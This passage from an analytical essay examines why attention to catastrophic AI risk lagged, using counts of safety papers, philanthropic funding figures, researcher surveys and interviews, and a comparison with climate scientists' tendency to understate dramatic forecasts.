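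Most of the growth in safety papers came from ordinary machine learning researchers outside the organisations that had promoted the subject. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available had such a link, or about 16 percent.

But a safety paper is not necessarily about a catastrophic scenario. Of the 2,328 safety papers, the largest group, 657, is on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Only 34 are mainly about scheming and deception, and 9 are mainly about control, which means preventing harm from a system that may be working against its operators. Together these make up less than 2 percent of the safety papers. Each paper has only one label, so some relevant work is counted under other topics, such as monitoring.

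A broader definition gives a similar picture for the earlier years. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research group that tracks scientific publications, estimates that about 45,000 articles related to AI safety came out between 2018 and 2023. The annual number more than quadrupled over that time, but safety was still only about 2 percent of AI research.

The funding figures are rougher. For 2024, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates a total of $111 million, including $64 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, puts its own 2024 commitments at $168 million in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Using that figure raises the 2024 total to about $216 million. The totals for 2025 and 2026 are sums of the entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of philanthropic funders.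 Some of these funders give through one another, so the sums count a little money twice. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient, which expects to commit over $1 billion.

Even after this growth, the sums are small beside what investors spend on AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. Philanthropic funding for safety that year was about 0.2 percent of that. The comparison is crude because it leaves out what companies and governments spend on safety and what investors spend outside the United States.

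### Who worries

Some researchers may have ignored catastrophic scenarios because they did not know the arguments about them. To test this for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied.

Field asked respondents how well they knew several AI safety terms. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency Omohundro had described in 2008, and 21 percent knew it fairly well or better. Respondents who knew such terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

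The link is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. And most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where they would have learned the terms and met other worried people.

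Field also gave respondents a short text to read, chosen at random from four. These included a piece by Stuart Russell, a vivid account of near-future AI, and an ordinary news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved, and by about the same amount whichever text people read. If ignorance were the main reason for low concern, Russell's text should have raised concern more than the news article did. But only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text, and people learn little about a field from a few pages.

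Interviews from August and September 2025 are a better guide to how researchers talk about the subject. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report that 20 of the 25 researchers they interviewed named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Many thought it would make the other risks worse by speeding everything up. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself.

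Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies were. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with the rare idea that changes a field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance.

Some of the difference may come from what each group sees. One former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had repeatedly seen arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. But people who expect rapid progress also tend to leave universities for the companies, and some participants pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate to impress investors.

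Some of the difference between companies and academia comes from what people feel free to say. Company staff said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. A PhD student said that anyone who raised it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics were afraid of losing funding.

These remarks are direct testimony, though from very few people, about the pressure that Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell described in AAAI's 2025 report. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations and most of the rest through papers and workshops on closely related subjects. The figure of 20 out of 25 is therefore weak evidence about the field as a whole. David Krueger had suggested in 2020 that a link with science fiction was keeping academics away, so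 he already had a view before the interviews. If a few academics still felt this pressure in 2025, after Hinton and Bengio had spoken out, it was probably stronger in 2009.

### Climate science and the least drama

Climate scientists, unlike AI researchers, have a long series of official forecasts and the measurements to check them against. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) collects studies that compared forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with what happened.

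In 2001 the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. It rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Summer ice in the Arctic shrank faster than in any of the models in the IPCC's 2007 report. The IPCC's projections all left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release. Temperatures rose about as predicted, and the IPCC was slightly more forceful about hurricanes than a later group of ten experts. The IPCC's first report, however, had overestimated both warming and sea level rise.

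Brysse and colleagues call this pattern "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. They also remember the criticism that follows a false alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared that year, though one did form in 2011. At the time, newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

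The West Antarctic ice sheet is the most useful comparison for AI. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, observers saw parts of the sheet changing much faster than models had predicted. The scientists writing the report could not reliably predict how ice flow would change, so they left such changes out and forecast that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Soon afterwards, several scientists working on their own published estimates of up to two metres. The IPCC's writers had explained the omission, but readers who saw only the numbers would have found them reassuring. Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups are more prone to such omissions than individuals. Many AI committees similarly had no model of an intelligence explosion and tended to say little about one.

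Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists, so they have evidence of what scientists believed. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that for many climate scenarios, scientists' best guesses had been more pessimistic than the ones they published. No member of the 2009 AI panel is known to have made a similar admission.

Not all climate scientists accept the argument. Gavin (2019), in a RealClimate blog post titled *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called the evidence "weak tea". He thought the examples showed a preference for what scientists can calculate rather than a fear of drama, and he pointed to researchers who had willingly made dramatic forecasts, including one that extended a curve to predict the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice. He also noted that the theory is hard to disprove, because reticent scientists won't admit to being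 reticent. A colleague called Stefan replied in the comments that such forecasters were exceptions. He wrote that scientists who take bold positions suffer for it, and that a report that needs consensus will move towards what most of its writers can accept.

Gavin's explanation would also fit the AI committees. A group that trusts only what it can calculate will leave an intelligence explosion out of its report even if no member is afraid of sounding foolish. The omission has the same effect on readers whether it comes from this standard of evidence or from fear.

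The comparison is limited because climate scientists underestimated the size of changes they could already measure, whereas the AI panel was judging something that had never happened. AI researchers also had a history of promising too much, so a sceptical panel in 2009 may have been correcting for that. The climate record makes it plausible that AI committees were biased towards undramatic conclusions, but it can't show that they were.

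### Rival explanations

The best explanation of what the 2009 panel wrote is that its members believed it. Their report could still have delayed attention to catastrophic scenarios, because reassurance discourages funders even when it is sincere.

Slow progress in AI is a serious alternative explanation for the limited attention to catastrophic scenarios, and the one Selman himself favoured. It accounts well for the years before 2012, when neural networks began to win image recognition contests by wide margins. But after seven years of rapid progress, safety still made up only 0.3 percent of papers at the main conferences, which slow progress explains less well. Researchers may have been waiting for systems that could do many tasks instead of one, which arrived with large language models.

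Commercial interest explains less than people often assume. In 2009 few companies had much to lose from talk of superintelligence, and the documented industry pressure on the European expert group concerned bans on existing products. By 2026 company leaders were signing warnings. Companies had a much clearer interest in avoiding limits on their products than in preventing research, some of which they paid for.

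A shortage of problems that researchers could work on probably did much to delay attention to catastrophic scenarios. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did not appear until 2016, and the subjects that have grown most since then need capable models to experiment on, such as today's large language models, which did not exist in 2009. But the shortage was partly a result of neglect, because problems become easier to work on when people are paid to define them. Omohundro's argument required no experiments, and some members of the 2009 panel had asked for a better definition of an intelligence explosion, which would have needed very little funding.

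### What the dates can separate

From 2009 to 2012, progress was slow, most experts were sincerely sceptical, good research problems were scarce, and the profession's main statement was reassuring. All four would have kept money away, so the dates cannot show how much each mattered. Applications that funding agencies rejected in those years might help show this, especially if reviewers quoted the panel.

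The panel could have delayed safety research by at most six years, the time between its report and the first grants. If it was responsible for all six years, and everything afterwards would otherwise have happened six years earlier, the main conferences would have reached a safety share of 8.3 percent in 2020 rather than 0.7 percent. This greatly overstates the panel's effect, because many of the recent papers study language models that did not exist in 2020. The delay was probably short for experimental research, but it could have been several years for work that needed only time to think.

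Later committees had less excuse, because AI progress was no longer slow. In 2019, the European group cut a specific recommendation that its own members had drafted, to invest in research on long-term risks. Nobody has shown that the Commission would have acted on it.

The case that moderation caused delay is strongest in policy. Spending on AI safety doubled between 2015 and 2016, but *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* reports that budgets for strategy grew by only about 20 percent, probably because technical work was easier to specify. Describing loss of control as a technical problem had brought in money, and most of it went to technical people. Nate Soares had brought the problem of racing to the White House's attention in 2016. Ten years later, *Pacing the Frontier* said that competition was stopping every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world still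 "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow down together. Some of those tools depend on recent technology, but long before anyone had built a dangerous system, governments could have begun working out how rivals might agree to slow down and check that everyone complied.
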